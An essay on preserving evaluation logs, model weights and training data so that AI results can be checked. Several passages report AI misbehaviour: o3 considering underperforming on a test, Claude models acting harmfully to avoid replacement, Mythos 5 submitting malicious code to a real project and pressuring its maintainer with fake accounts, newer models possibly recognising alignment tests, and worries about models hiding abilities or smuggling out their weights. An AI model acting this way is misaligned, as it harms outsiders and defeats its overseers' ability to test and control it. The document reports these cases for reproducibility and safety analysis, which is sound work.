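Kirgis and colleagues argue that companies should release the logs behind a new model's scores by default, with controlled access where necessary. They expect companies to object that release would leak test questions, reveal trade secrets or violate privacy. Some of the material is also dangerous, and these concerns apply to different parts of the log.

Publishing transcripts is a serious problem for tests that rely on secret questions, because later models may train on the transcripts and agents may look them up during a test. Kirgis's team lists cases of agents finding answers in blog posts and on a site that hosts benchmark data. To prevent leaks, Arjmandi releases the code and summary figures but keeps all 256 of the study's tasks private, so readers cannot check the marking for themselves. The objection to publishing is much weaker for tests whose questions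 are already public. The leaderboards for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench have begun publishing logs alongside scores. For secret tests, the company could release the transcripts when the test goes out of use.

Some logs contain hazardous material, such as working cyberattacks or instructions for handling a pathogen. The case for keeping these logs secret is strong and likely to last, because the information remains dangerous after the model is retired. The company can still publish the evaluation settings and overall results, and let vetted specialists read the transcripts on its premises.

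Personal data is usually easier to handle, because many tests use invented customers. Logs based on real conversations need more care, because removing names may not be enough if other details identify someone. Altering the text can also prevent an exact rerun.

Hidden reasoning is the hardest part of an evaluation log to archive. Companies have a commercial reason to conceal the reasoning a model produces before it answers, because rivals could use it to train their own models. But it may be the only place where a problem shows. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately underperforming on a test and then answered honestly. Its final answers would have looked the same if it had never considered this. Even the people running a test may not see this material. ARC Prize calls the reasoning state that its adapter preserves "opaque", so its own logs of the 99.9%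 run may not show how GPT-6 Astra reached its moves, and only OpenAI could archive that reasoning.

A company with good reasons for secrecy can keep its transcripts private and still publish a separate hash for each one on the day it announces a score. This would guard against later changes and improve the EU's sampling rule. The company now draws the five random transcripts itself, and the AI Office has to trust that they are random. If the hashes were already public, the AI Office could choose the five transcripts.

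## Archiving model weights

An outsider has to run the model to try a new test or check that a log is genuine. Running it requires the weights and many other things.

### What a rerun needs

| Component | What it does | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Splits text into tokens and gives each a number | The model receives the wrong numbers and produces nonsense |
| Prompt format | Marks where instructions, user messages and tool results begin and end | The model still answers, but often less well |
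| Inference code | Does the arithmetic that turns weights and a prompt into an answer | The weights are a list of numbers with no instructions |
| Numerical precision | Sets how finely the computer rounds each number | A more coarsely rounded copy may score differently |
| Safety filters | Block or redirect some requests and answers | The checker tests a different product |
| Harness | Supplies tools, memory and retries | The new score isn't comparable with the old one |
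| Compatible hardware | Runs the inference code | Somebody has to rewrite the code for other chips |

A company may train a model with two bytes for each weight and then reduce the precision to one byte or less by rounding, which makes the model cheaper to run. If the company tested one version and sold the other, the archive needs both versions.

Hardware is the hardest component to preserve, because code written for today's chips probably won't run unchanged in 20 years. A custodian can rewrite the code but then needs a way to check that the restored model matches the original. The company could deposit a few hundred reference prompts and the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next token. If the restored copy produces nearly the same probabilities, the restoration has worked.

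### Why the same weights give different answers

Random word choice can make a rerun differ from the original. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, because computers round their sums and the rounded result depends on the order of addition.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because it rounds as it goes. Suppose it keeps only three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000, the result rounds back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model does billions of these sums for each token. A server that handles many customers at once may also split the sums differently depending on how many requests arrive together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change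 which one ranks first. Every later token depends on which one is chosen, so two answers to the same prompt may soon have little in common.

The overall variation can be large. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study in which AI models reviewed papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave identical scores in ten repeated reviews for only 56.5% of the papers. That figure doesn't separate the effects of rounding from those of ordinary random sampling, but both affect anyone checking a result.

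A rerun therefore needs a tolerance, meaning the largest gap that chance could plausibly explain. The company can measure the variation by repeating the test several times before it deposits the model. Suppose its five runs have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and an outside checker runs two more. The standard error of the gap between the two averages is 0.8 × √(1/5 + 1/2), or about 0.67 points. Doubling that gives a tolerance of 1.3 points, but five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the usual statistical correction widens it to about 1.9 points. The checker should set the tolerance before starting the rerun, because otherwise both sides will be tempted to choose one that suits them.

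Existing disagreements between published scores are a bad guide to the tolerance for replication. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, examined papers on models that analyse satellite images. They found 252 cases where at least two papers reported a score for the same model on the same test, apparently using the same method. The median gap was only 0.1 points, perhaps partly because some papers had copied their figures from others. But 47 of the gaps were five points or more, whereas repeat runs typically differ by about one. On the same test of mapping cashew plantations, one paper reported a score of 30.1 for a model called CROMA and another reported 62.2. Unrecorded differences in method probably explain many of these gaps, and a tolerance wide enough to cover them would allow almost any replication to pass.

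### Cheap to store, expensive to serve

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. If storage costs three cents per gigabyte a month, a copy costs $60 a month. A company that kept 50 snapshots a year would add 100 terabytes each year, which would raise its monthly bill by $3,000.

Running the model costs far more than storing it because the weights have to sit in the fast memory of specialised chips. If each chip has 200 gigabytes, the weights fill ten chips, and working space might bring the total to 16. At $3 per chip per hour, keeping 16 chips ready all year costs about $420,000, and a popular model needs many such sets. Loading the archived model onto one set for a two-day rerun costs about $2,300. These prices are assumptions, but the comparison would hold even if they were far off.

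According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models served. Anthropic describes preserving the weights as a small, low-cost step. A duty to store old models and load them on request would therefore be much lighter than a duty to keep them all publicly available.

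Loading on request also suits the way researchers use old models. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked the use of 62 language models in research papers. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and use of those released in 2023 peaked after about 18 months. Newer models have had less time to show a late peak, so the time to peak may have shortened by less than this. Still, few researchers will want any particular old model in a given month, and those few could share a machine.

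### What researchers lose when a model retires

Researchers often publish results about models that have been retired or soon will be. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,931 mentions of the 50 most-used language models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of the mentions, the company had retired the model by the time the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5 for retirement on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release.

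The 42% figure is probably too low, because the researchers could not count models such as GPT-4o that will presumably be retired but had no announced retirement date. However, many of these papers make claims that nobody will ever want to check.

So far, missing models account for only a small part of the difficulty in reproducing AI research. In July 2026 SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, used AI agents to test all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Four relied on models that companies had already withdrawn, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026). Missing files, broken software and results that did not match the paper were far more common. The agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight papers. 机器之心 reports this as eight of 105 completed reproductions, while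 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, reports it as eight of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims.

An archive of weights could have helped with at most four of the 168 papers. But SAI ran its test in the same month as the conference, and developers will retire more of the models as the papers age. Cost would also remain an obstacle, since SAI estimated that a full rerun would take about $8,900 for the median paper and more than $100,000 for 17 of the papers.

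### Obsolete or never true

In November 2026, Queen and Zou retested 50 published findings on 20 models and classed 44% of them as expired. A finding can expire only if it was once true, which is hard to establish without the original model.

Suppose a 2024 paper reported that a chatbot gave worse medical advice to patients who wrote in slang, and that today's chatbots show no such effect. The paper may have been right but is now obsolete because the companies fixed the fault, or its result may have been a fluke or a marking error. Tests on new models can't distinguish between these explanations. If the archived model still shows the effect under the original settings, the finding was real. If it doesn't, the paper was probably wrong or described its methods badly. The difference matters to a regulator assessing the next model, because an obsolete finding suggests that companies can fix this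 kind of fault.

Archived weights are useful only if the paper that reports results from them identifies the exact model. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 studies and reports, found that few named the exact system they had tested. The newest model in each was typically about nine months old at publication. The audit recommends treating such results as historical measurements, which can remain accurate indefinitely, and updating only the claims about what AI can do now.

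Companies can also easily answer criticism by saying that the tested model was out of date. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact reported that chatbots were spreading misinformation about AI-generated images and other subjects. Google replied that the study had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and that the chatbot consistently debunked the claims when Google retested them on the Gemini website. Full Fact could not tell which versions the public apps were running. Google may well be right, but an outsider would need both versions to check.

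Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, largely avoid this problem. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, the columnist Kevin Roose criticises an Oxford study of AI health advice for relying on three older models. One of them was Llama 3, and because Meta published its weights, researchers can still check that part of the study. *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial* (Alvy, 2026) describes a network of volunteers who keep copies of open-weight models on their own computers, giving priority to those most likely to vanish. Volunteers cannot do this for proprietary models because they never receive the files.

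### Anthropic's promise to keep its weights

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly. The promise also covers future models it uses heavily inside the company, and lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". When Anthropic retires a model, it interviews the model about its development and use, and keeps the transcript with its own analysis.

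Anthropic gives four reasons for preserving model weights. In tests, some Claude models have taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced, and promising to preserve them might make retirement less threatening. Some users are attached to particular models. Researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. Most speculatively, the models might have interests that retirement could harm.

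Of the reasons for Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights, only research comes close to replication, and the promise doesn't go far enough to support it. Anthropic has not committed to keeping the inference code, the safety filters or the evaluation harnesses behind its published scores. The promise excludes snapshots tested during training unless Anthropic released them or used them heavily, and it gives outsiders no right to run the preserved models.

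Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to all paying users of its chat service and to developers on request. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intends to grant those requests liberally but is not promising the same for every future model. A researcher who published a result on Opus 3 can therefore probably still repeat it, although Anthropic could end this access.

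Anthropic chose Opus 3 largely for its character, which many users and researchers find compelling. Claude Sonnet 3.5 would have been a stronger candidate for protecting published research, because Wolfrath's team found 172 biomedical papers that used it, compared with 70 for Opus 3. People who care about the models' own interests might choose differently. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, objects to taking models out of service at all, on the grounds that many older Claude models seem strongly averse to it. Archiving the weights would not meet that objection, since the models would still be out of service.

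Other companies' retirement schedules cover when customers will lose access to a model, not whether the company will keep its weights. Google withdrew Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2025, xAI withdrew Grok 3 in May 2026, and OpenAI scheduled GPT-4 and several other models for retirement on 23 October 2026. These companies may keep all these weights, since storing them is cheap and they could be useful internally. But researchers can't rely on a private practice that a company is free to change. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 after users protested its removal, so a retired model can return quickly if the company wants it to.

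Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models. For those models, a rerun doesn't depend on the developer's retention policy.

### Replaying an incident

Investigators who can still run a model can find out how it would have behaved in slightly different circumstances. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute left the internet connection on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Mythos took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack did no real-world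 harm, according to AISI (2026).

In the log, Mythos called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. No one could tell from the log whether Mythos would have stopped if given clear evidence that they were real.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed Mythos's run from just before it submitted the malicious code. They first had the transcript up to that point condensed into a summary, as long-running agents routinely do with their own work. They then added to it up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator generated the replies from the outside world so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, the researchers asked Mythos whether an attack would harm a real person.

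After about four edits, Mythos usually answered that the attack would do harm and was outside the task, but it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. That result is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 31%, and any rate in that range is worrying.

The team also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had deleted Mythos 5 when the successor came out, investigators working with Mythos 5.1 might have concluded that the July incident was a fluke.

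The comparison doesn't prove that Anthropic fixed the problem. The newer Claude models may have behaved well because they recognised an alignment test (a check on whether a model stays within its limits). Their reasoning mentioned the possibility of such a test much more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of samples. The replay was also an approximation, because it used simulated replies instead of the real internet.

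Unlike an ordinary university team, the institute could read the models' full reasoning and run them with their cyber safeguards off, and it had agreed with Anthropic on who could see the unredacted transcripts. It also needed the original transcript, because it could not have worked out from the weights alone where to start the replay.

### Theft, bankruptcy and the case for deletion

The small size that makes weights cheap to archive also makes them easy to steal. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy two terabytes in about four and a half hours. If a company capped outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights at ten megabits per second, the same theft would take more than 18 days, which would give security staff time to notice. A disconnected drive in a vault can't be copied over a network, but someone could carry it out of the building.

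An extra copy of the weights need not add much risk if it stays encrypted and offline. The copies that serve customers are probably more exposed, because they run on networked machines that staff have to maintain. The risk grows when outsiders run the archived model, because someone has to decrypt it and load it onto a working computer. It also grows if one custodian holds every company's weights, because a single break-in could expose them all. Storing each company's weights at a separate site would be safer but would require more guards and buildings.

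Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company does, so it would not protect the weights if the company went bankrupt. The weights would be among a failed company's most valuable assets, and its creditors would want to sell them. The buyer might have no interest in helping anyone check the old company's results. Under British trial rules, the chief investigator takes over the duty to keep records if the company running the trial fails, but an AI company that tests its own models has nobody in that position. A copy held outside the company would solve the problem if the deposit agreement also bound whoever buys the company.

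In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström argues that Anthropic should not have promised to preserve its models' weights. He imagines a model that is found, some time after release, to be extremely good at building biological weapons, hacking or improving itself. Companies have often discovered new abilities after release, and a capable model might hide its abilities during testing. Häggström thinks the company should be able to shut such a model down at once, and that keeping the weights could be unacceptably reckless because an outsider might steal them, or the model or another AI system might smuggle them out.

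One of his readers suggested keeping the dangerous model in a secure offline facility, where safety researchers could study it until a fixed deletion date. This would remove most of the risk of escape, because a file on a disconnected drive can't do anything by itself, but insiders could still steal it. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, even a small chance of theft might outweigh anything researchers could learn.

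I think Häggström is right that a preservation rule needs an exception for dangerous models, but the company should not be able to invoke it alone. A company whose model has just done something embarrassing has its own reasons to delete it, and could easily describe the deletion as a precaution. Someone outside the company should confirm the danger first, and the company should keep the logs and test results after deleting the weights. Deletion would achieve little if copies had already leaked, or if a more capable model with the same dangerous skills were still running.

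### Who should hold the copy

| Custodian | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Already has the weights and knows how to run them | Could alter or delete them, and might go bankrupt |
| A state body | Can outlast the company and has access to secret facilities | Might want to use the model itself, and foreign companies may not trust it |
| An independent custodian | Has no stake in the result | Needs steady funding and a level of security that few non-profits can afford |

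Having the company store its own model weights is the cheapest option but the least convincing, because the company would be supplying the evidence in any dispute over whether it tested the model it sold. The FDA doesn't let drug sponsors hold reserve samples for the same reason. With a published hash, others could detect a swapped file but couldn't recover a deleted one.

A state body such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) already has staff who can run frontier models and interpret the results, but expertise in testing doesn't guarantee security. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July incident that the institute's security team discovered after noticing unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. No weights were involved, and the institute has since tightened its security, but a company asked to deposit its weights there could reasonably ask what has changed. Governments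 are also customers for AI, and an intelligence agency might be tempted to use the archived copy.

Research libraries have the most experience of keeping material independently of its producers. Cohen (2026), in *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save*, describes preserving material and providing access to it as their twin responsibilities. For model weights, it would be safer to separate these responsibilities. One body could store an encrypted copy that it cannot decrypt, while approved researchers run the model on the AI company's machines.

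The encryption key can also be split, using a standard method, into five parts, any three of which are enough to open the file. The company, the custodian, a government body and two universities could each hold one part. No single holder could open the copy alone, and neither could someone who stole one holder's part. If the company failed or refused to cooperate, the other four could still recover the model.

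The deposit agreement would have to list the events that would permit opening the copy, such as bankruptcy, an official investigation or a serious dispute about a retired model. It should also require the custodian to load and run the model soon after the deposit, while the engineers who built it can still explain what is missing, such as the tokenizer.

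## Archiving training data

A checker can use the weights and logs to establish how a model behaved in a test, but needs some record of the training data to find out whether the model saw the answers in training or whose work it learned from. This data can be difficult to archive because the law sometimes requires a company to destroy part of it. Such requirements are rarer for weights.

### What a training corpus contains

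Companies that sell proprietary models say little about the size of their training data, so the best figures come from companies that publish weights. Willison reports that Inkling, an open-weight model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. If all those tokens were text, at about four bytes each, they would fill 180 terabytes, or 90 times the space of a trillion-weight model. Storing them would cost $5,400 a month at three cents per gigabyte. The original images and video would take far more space.

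Much of the text in a typical training corpus comes from the web. Companies also license material from publishers, and some train on customers' conversations where their terms allow it. Other models write a growing share of the rest, and the origin of this synthetic data can be contentious. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* describes engineers who kept collecting Claude's answers through personal accounts after Anthropic had cut off the company's access. A useful record of synthetic data would include which model wrote it and how the company obtained it.

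In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, which don't exist until training is under way. The model attempts practice tasks such as fixing a bug, software scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A company that copied its data the day before training began would miss these attempts, along with the scoring code that determined what the model learned.

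Companies can also lose data by accident. According to the same article in The Decoder, an xAI employee deleted critical training data, which set the work back by weeks.

### Corpus, manifest and index

An archive could keep three different things.

| Record | What it contains | What a checker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | Every document, image, conversation and practice task, in the order of use | Almost anything about the data, including what the model would be like without some of it, if somebody pays for retraining |
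| Manifest | A list of the items with their sources, dates, licences and hashes, but not their contents | Whether a particular file went in, when the company got it and from where |
| Searchable index | A lookup structure that finds any phrase in the corpus | Whether a test question or a passage from somebody's draft appears, and how often |

A manifest is fairly small. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, a corpus of 45 trillion tokens has 45 billion documents. At 150 bytes per entry, the manifest would take up less than seven terabytes. The EU already asks companies for a public summary of their training data, but the official template is much less detailed than a manifest. For web data, the EU asks most companies to name only the largest tenth of the domains they scraped, not individual pages.

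A manifest's weakness is that a hash matches only an identical file. If a website reprinted an exam question with one extra space, nobody could detect the question from the page's hash. A company can partly fix this by hashing short overlapping runs of words as well as whole files. A 60-word question contains 48 runs of 13 words. Changing one word in the middle breaks 13 of them, and the other 35 still match. Hashing these runs makes the manifest far larger, and it would still miss a thorough paraphrase.

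An index works better in such cases, because the checker can try different phrases and read the surrounding text. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, offers a public tool called OLMoTrace that finds passages in the training data with the same wording as an answer from one of its OLMo models, usually within seconds. But somebody with unlimited use of an index could reconstruct whole documents by searching for one phrase after another. An index of a proprietary corpus is therefore about as sensitive as the corpus itself, so the company or a custodian would have to run the searches.

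Finding a passage in the training data that matches a model's answer also doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer. The computer scientist Nicolas Papernot told Canadian legislators in January 2024 that it was technically impossible to trace a model's prediction back to the data behind it (openparliament.ca, 2024). Researchers have since developed better ways to estimate which data influenced an answer, but a matching passage is still only evidence that the model was exposed to that text.

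### Retraining is a poor reason to keep everything

Only retraining needs the full corpus in its original order, and few outsiders could afford it.

OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute released in November 2025, is a good test because its developers published nearly everything, including the data, code, settings and snapshots saved during training. The institute estimated that training the largest version, with 32 billion weights, took 56 days on 1,024 chips, or about $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. The computing needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights used for each token times the number of tokens. Inkling uses 41 billion of its 975 billion weights for each token and was trained on about eight times as much data as OLMo 3, so repeating its training might cost ten times as much, perhaps $25 million. The most capable proprietary models probably cost much more.

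Chance would also make the retrained model differ from the original. Tonkin and Tourte, in *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems*, cite evidence that the same experiment can give significantly different results on different cloud platforms. They expect repeated runs to be similar on average, which is often true of headline scores but much less true of particular behaviours. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) gave the language model BERT the same final training 100 times, changing only the random elements. On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On questions that required noticing that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", they scored between 0% and 66%. BERT is tiny by today's standards, and larger models may vary less. Still, if the original model deceived its testers and a retrained one didn't, the difference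 might be due to chance.

Even a complete corpus may not be enough to repeat the training, because developers often change the training setup partway through. Marin, an open project led from Stanford, publishes its experiments while they run, including the failures. Its team changed the data mix while training its 8-billion-weight model, and altered the design of its 32-billion-weight model mid-run to stop sudden jumps in the error. Anyone repeating either run would need a record of these changes as well as the data.

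Apertus, a Swiss model with up to 70 billion weights, was trained only on openly available data, and its developers published the scripts for rebuilding the corpus. They also removed pages from old web crawls if the site's owner had since opted out of AI training. A team that rebuilt the corpus today and applied today's opt-outs would end up with less data than the original.

These projects are valuable for other reasons. Researchers can search the data and test causal claims by resuming from a saved snapshot with some data added or removed, which takes a small fraction of the compute of a full run. A company that wanted to support such tests would need to keep a few snapshots and the relevant part of the data, which is much less demanding than keeping the whole corpus.

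### Looking for test answers

When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it tried to remove test questions from the corpus by looking for shared runs of 13 words, but a bug left some of them in. The company judged that retraining the model would cost too much, so it instead searched for the overlaps, removed the affected questions from each test and compared the scores with and without them.

A checker could do the same with an index and a log that records the mark for each question. Suppose a model answers 310 of 500 questions correctly, or 62%, and a search finds 100 of the questions in its training data. If the model got 90 of those right, it got 220 of the other 400 right, or 55%. The seven-point drop may exaggerate the effect of the leak, because famous questions spread across the web and may also be easier. The checker can test this by looking at the scores of an older model whose training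 ended before the leak. If that model also did much better on the 100 questions, they are probably just easier.

Searching training data for a benchmark's exact wording works less well for finding practice tasks that imitate it. A company might write thousands of tasks in the benchmark's style without copying any, and training on them would raise the model's score more than its general ability. The checker would have to read a sample of the practice tasks and judge how closely they resemble the test.

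Without an index, outsiders have to infer the contents of a corpus from the model's behaviour. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's models recognised 34 books from O'Reilly Media, including chapters behind a paywall. In the test, a model has to pick the exact wording of a passage from among paraphrases. If it does better on books published before its training ended than on later ones, it was probably trained on the earlier books. GPT-4o scored 82% on the paywalled text, on a scale where 50% is guessing.

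That is suggestive, but 34 books is a small sample and one of the researchers founded the publisher. GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model, recognised neither the paywalled nor the public text, most likely because small models memorise less. An outsider who finds no sign of a book therefore can't conclude that the company left it out of the training data, but a search of the corpus could answer the question in seconds.

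### Buckmaster and OpenAI

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked for almost a year on problems close to Navier–Stokes when OpenAI announced its solution in September 2026. According to Willison, they used both Claude and OpenAI's Codex heavily, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex.

Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had been able to see those sessions or had trained on them. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the company told him the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. "I do not know whether our data was used," he wrote, adding that he was not accusing anyone. Scientific American reports that he also didn't know how OpenAI had reconstructed the details of their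 approach so quickly.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release. It began its effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and later learned that the rumour was about the pair. It points out that the proofs differ significantly. Buckmaster and Alpöge's result for the related Euler equations has an outside force acting on the fluid, while the result from OpenAI's agents has none. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so any resemblance could have an innocent explanation.

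OpenAI's statements about training are harder to reconcile. A day after conceding that it could not rule out some help from de-identified user data, the company said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, asked why the denial covered only two months. That period includes the August breakthrough, probably the most valuable material, but leaves out most of the year's drafts. Both statements could be true if the training data included older sessions but not yet the recent ones.

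Two records would settle the matter. The first is the agents' prompts and tool calls, which would show whether OpenAI staff passed on anything more than the rumour and whether the agents read anything they shouldn't have. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. But the prompts can't show what the model learned beforehand. That would require the second record, of which user sessions went into training for both model versions that OpenAI used during the effort.

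A manifest might fail here because de-identification removes the link between a conversation and an account. A search for Buckmaster's name would find nothing even if his drafts were there. He still has the drafts, so a custodian could search an index for their unusual phrases and formulas. If OpenAI used a model to rewrite conversations into new training text, the wording would have changed, and the checker would also need a record of which conversations each rewritten text came from.

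*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that no evidence proves the model trained on the pair's private work. A thorough search of the training data would nearly clear OpenAI if it found none of their drafts. Finding the drafts would prove only that the model had been exposed to them, and mathematicians would still disagree about how much that had helped.

Other mathematicians have asked similar questions. Andreas Thom of TU Dresden had discussed related work in ChatGPT before OpenAI announced the first known example of a non-sofic group, which group theorists had long sought. Notebookcheck reports that he asked OpenAI whether his chats had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked on the proof. He says OpenAI replied in a single line that this did not happen, and he thinks the reply answered only the second question.

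### The Copenhagen team and Anthropic

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a discovery in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 Claude agents searched databases for 21 hours and noticed an enzyme next to a long series of repeated DNA segments. Scientists also first noticed CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, as an odd pattern of repeats. Anthropic said Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

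Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than one, but had not published. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) relays his account from the *New York Times* that the team regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, shared unpublished information with it, and now worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that information. Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication on the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its biologists cannot read such transcripts.

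Anthropic's denial is easier to test than OpenAI's because it is broader. Finding a single transcript from the Copenhagen team in the corpus would refute it. The team's nickname for the enzymes, "jumbotrons", is an ideal search term because the word normally means a giant stadium screen and is unlikely to appear beside viral enzymes in anyone else's text.

According to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre also thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, though he did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic's own documents differ slightly on this. Its announcement limits the scientists' part to the first prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report says that the initial search ran without human intervention, but that in the second phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude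 wrote and ran the code". The prompts, which needn't be long, would help resolve how much people guided the search, but the training data would not.

The technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, relies on session transcripts in which Claude spotted the repeats by reading the DNA directly. It also traces this ability to internal signals in the Mythos 5 model that respond to repeated DNA. If outsiders could confirm both findings, they would have good evidence that Claude could make the discovery without remembering anyone's draft. The evidence would not be conclusive, because a model that had read about the enzymes might look at them more closely.

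The corpus and the prompts are not enough to determine who deserves credit. The Copenhagen team can prove what it knew, and when, from its own dated files. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that some biologists think there was little to take credit for, because finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and nobody yet knows what this one does.

In both disputes, the prompt logs would be enough to answer at least half of the question, and they are far easier to keep than a corpus. The agents in Anthropic's search used 215.6 million tokens, which is less than a gigabyte of text. Even the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote on Navier–Stokes would fit on a laptop. A company that can't afford to archive its corpus can still afford to keep the prompts behind a discovery it has announced.

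### Duties to delete

A duty to keep training data would collide with several duties to destroy it.

The most expensive example is a copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a group of authors sued over millions of books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files, except any it has to preserve for other legal reasons. The settlement doesn't require Anthropic to destroy any models.

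Privacy law works more gradually. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to erase their personal data, so a corpus that complies with the law may shrink every month. Tonkin and Tourte describe this already happening in social media research. Researchers often share a dataset as a list of message numbers, and anyone who wants the text has to download it from the platform. As users delete their accounts, each new copy differs slightly from the last.

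Under the GDPR, a company can refuse to erase data that another law obliges it to keep, and in some cases data needed for scientific research or legal claims. A company that kept its corpus because a statute required it would therefore have stronger grounds for refusing than one that kept it voluntarily.

Keeping data, even for one purpose, can alarm the people it describes. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, including those that users had chosen to delete, because the *New York Times* and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI fought the order as an invasion of privacy, and its duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

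No exception is conceivable for some material, such as images of child sexual abuse. LAION-5B was a list of more than five billion web images, with links and captions, that a German non-profit compiled for training image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it had found more than 3,000 entries suspected of leading to such images, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the list within days. In August 2024 it issued a new version with 2,236 links removed. It had identified these by comparing its entries with hashes from child-protection groups, so its staff didn't need to look at the pictures.

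LAION's experience shows both a benefit and a risk of publishing manifests. Stanford's researchers could find the illegal images only because LAION had published its list, while companies that train on secret image collections face no such scrutiny. But the list also directed anyone who downloaded it to the illegal material, and old copies still circulate.

Regulators can also order a company to destroy the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent, and in 2022 it imposed a similar order on the diet company WW over children's data. European privacy regulators have said they could also order the erasure of a model developed with unlawfully processed data. An archive could keep the test logs after such an order, but nobody could rerun the tests on the deleted model.

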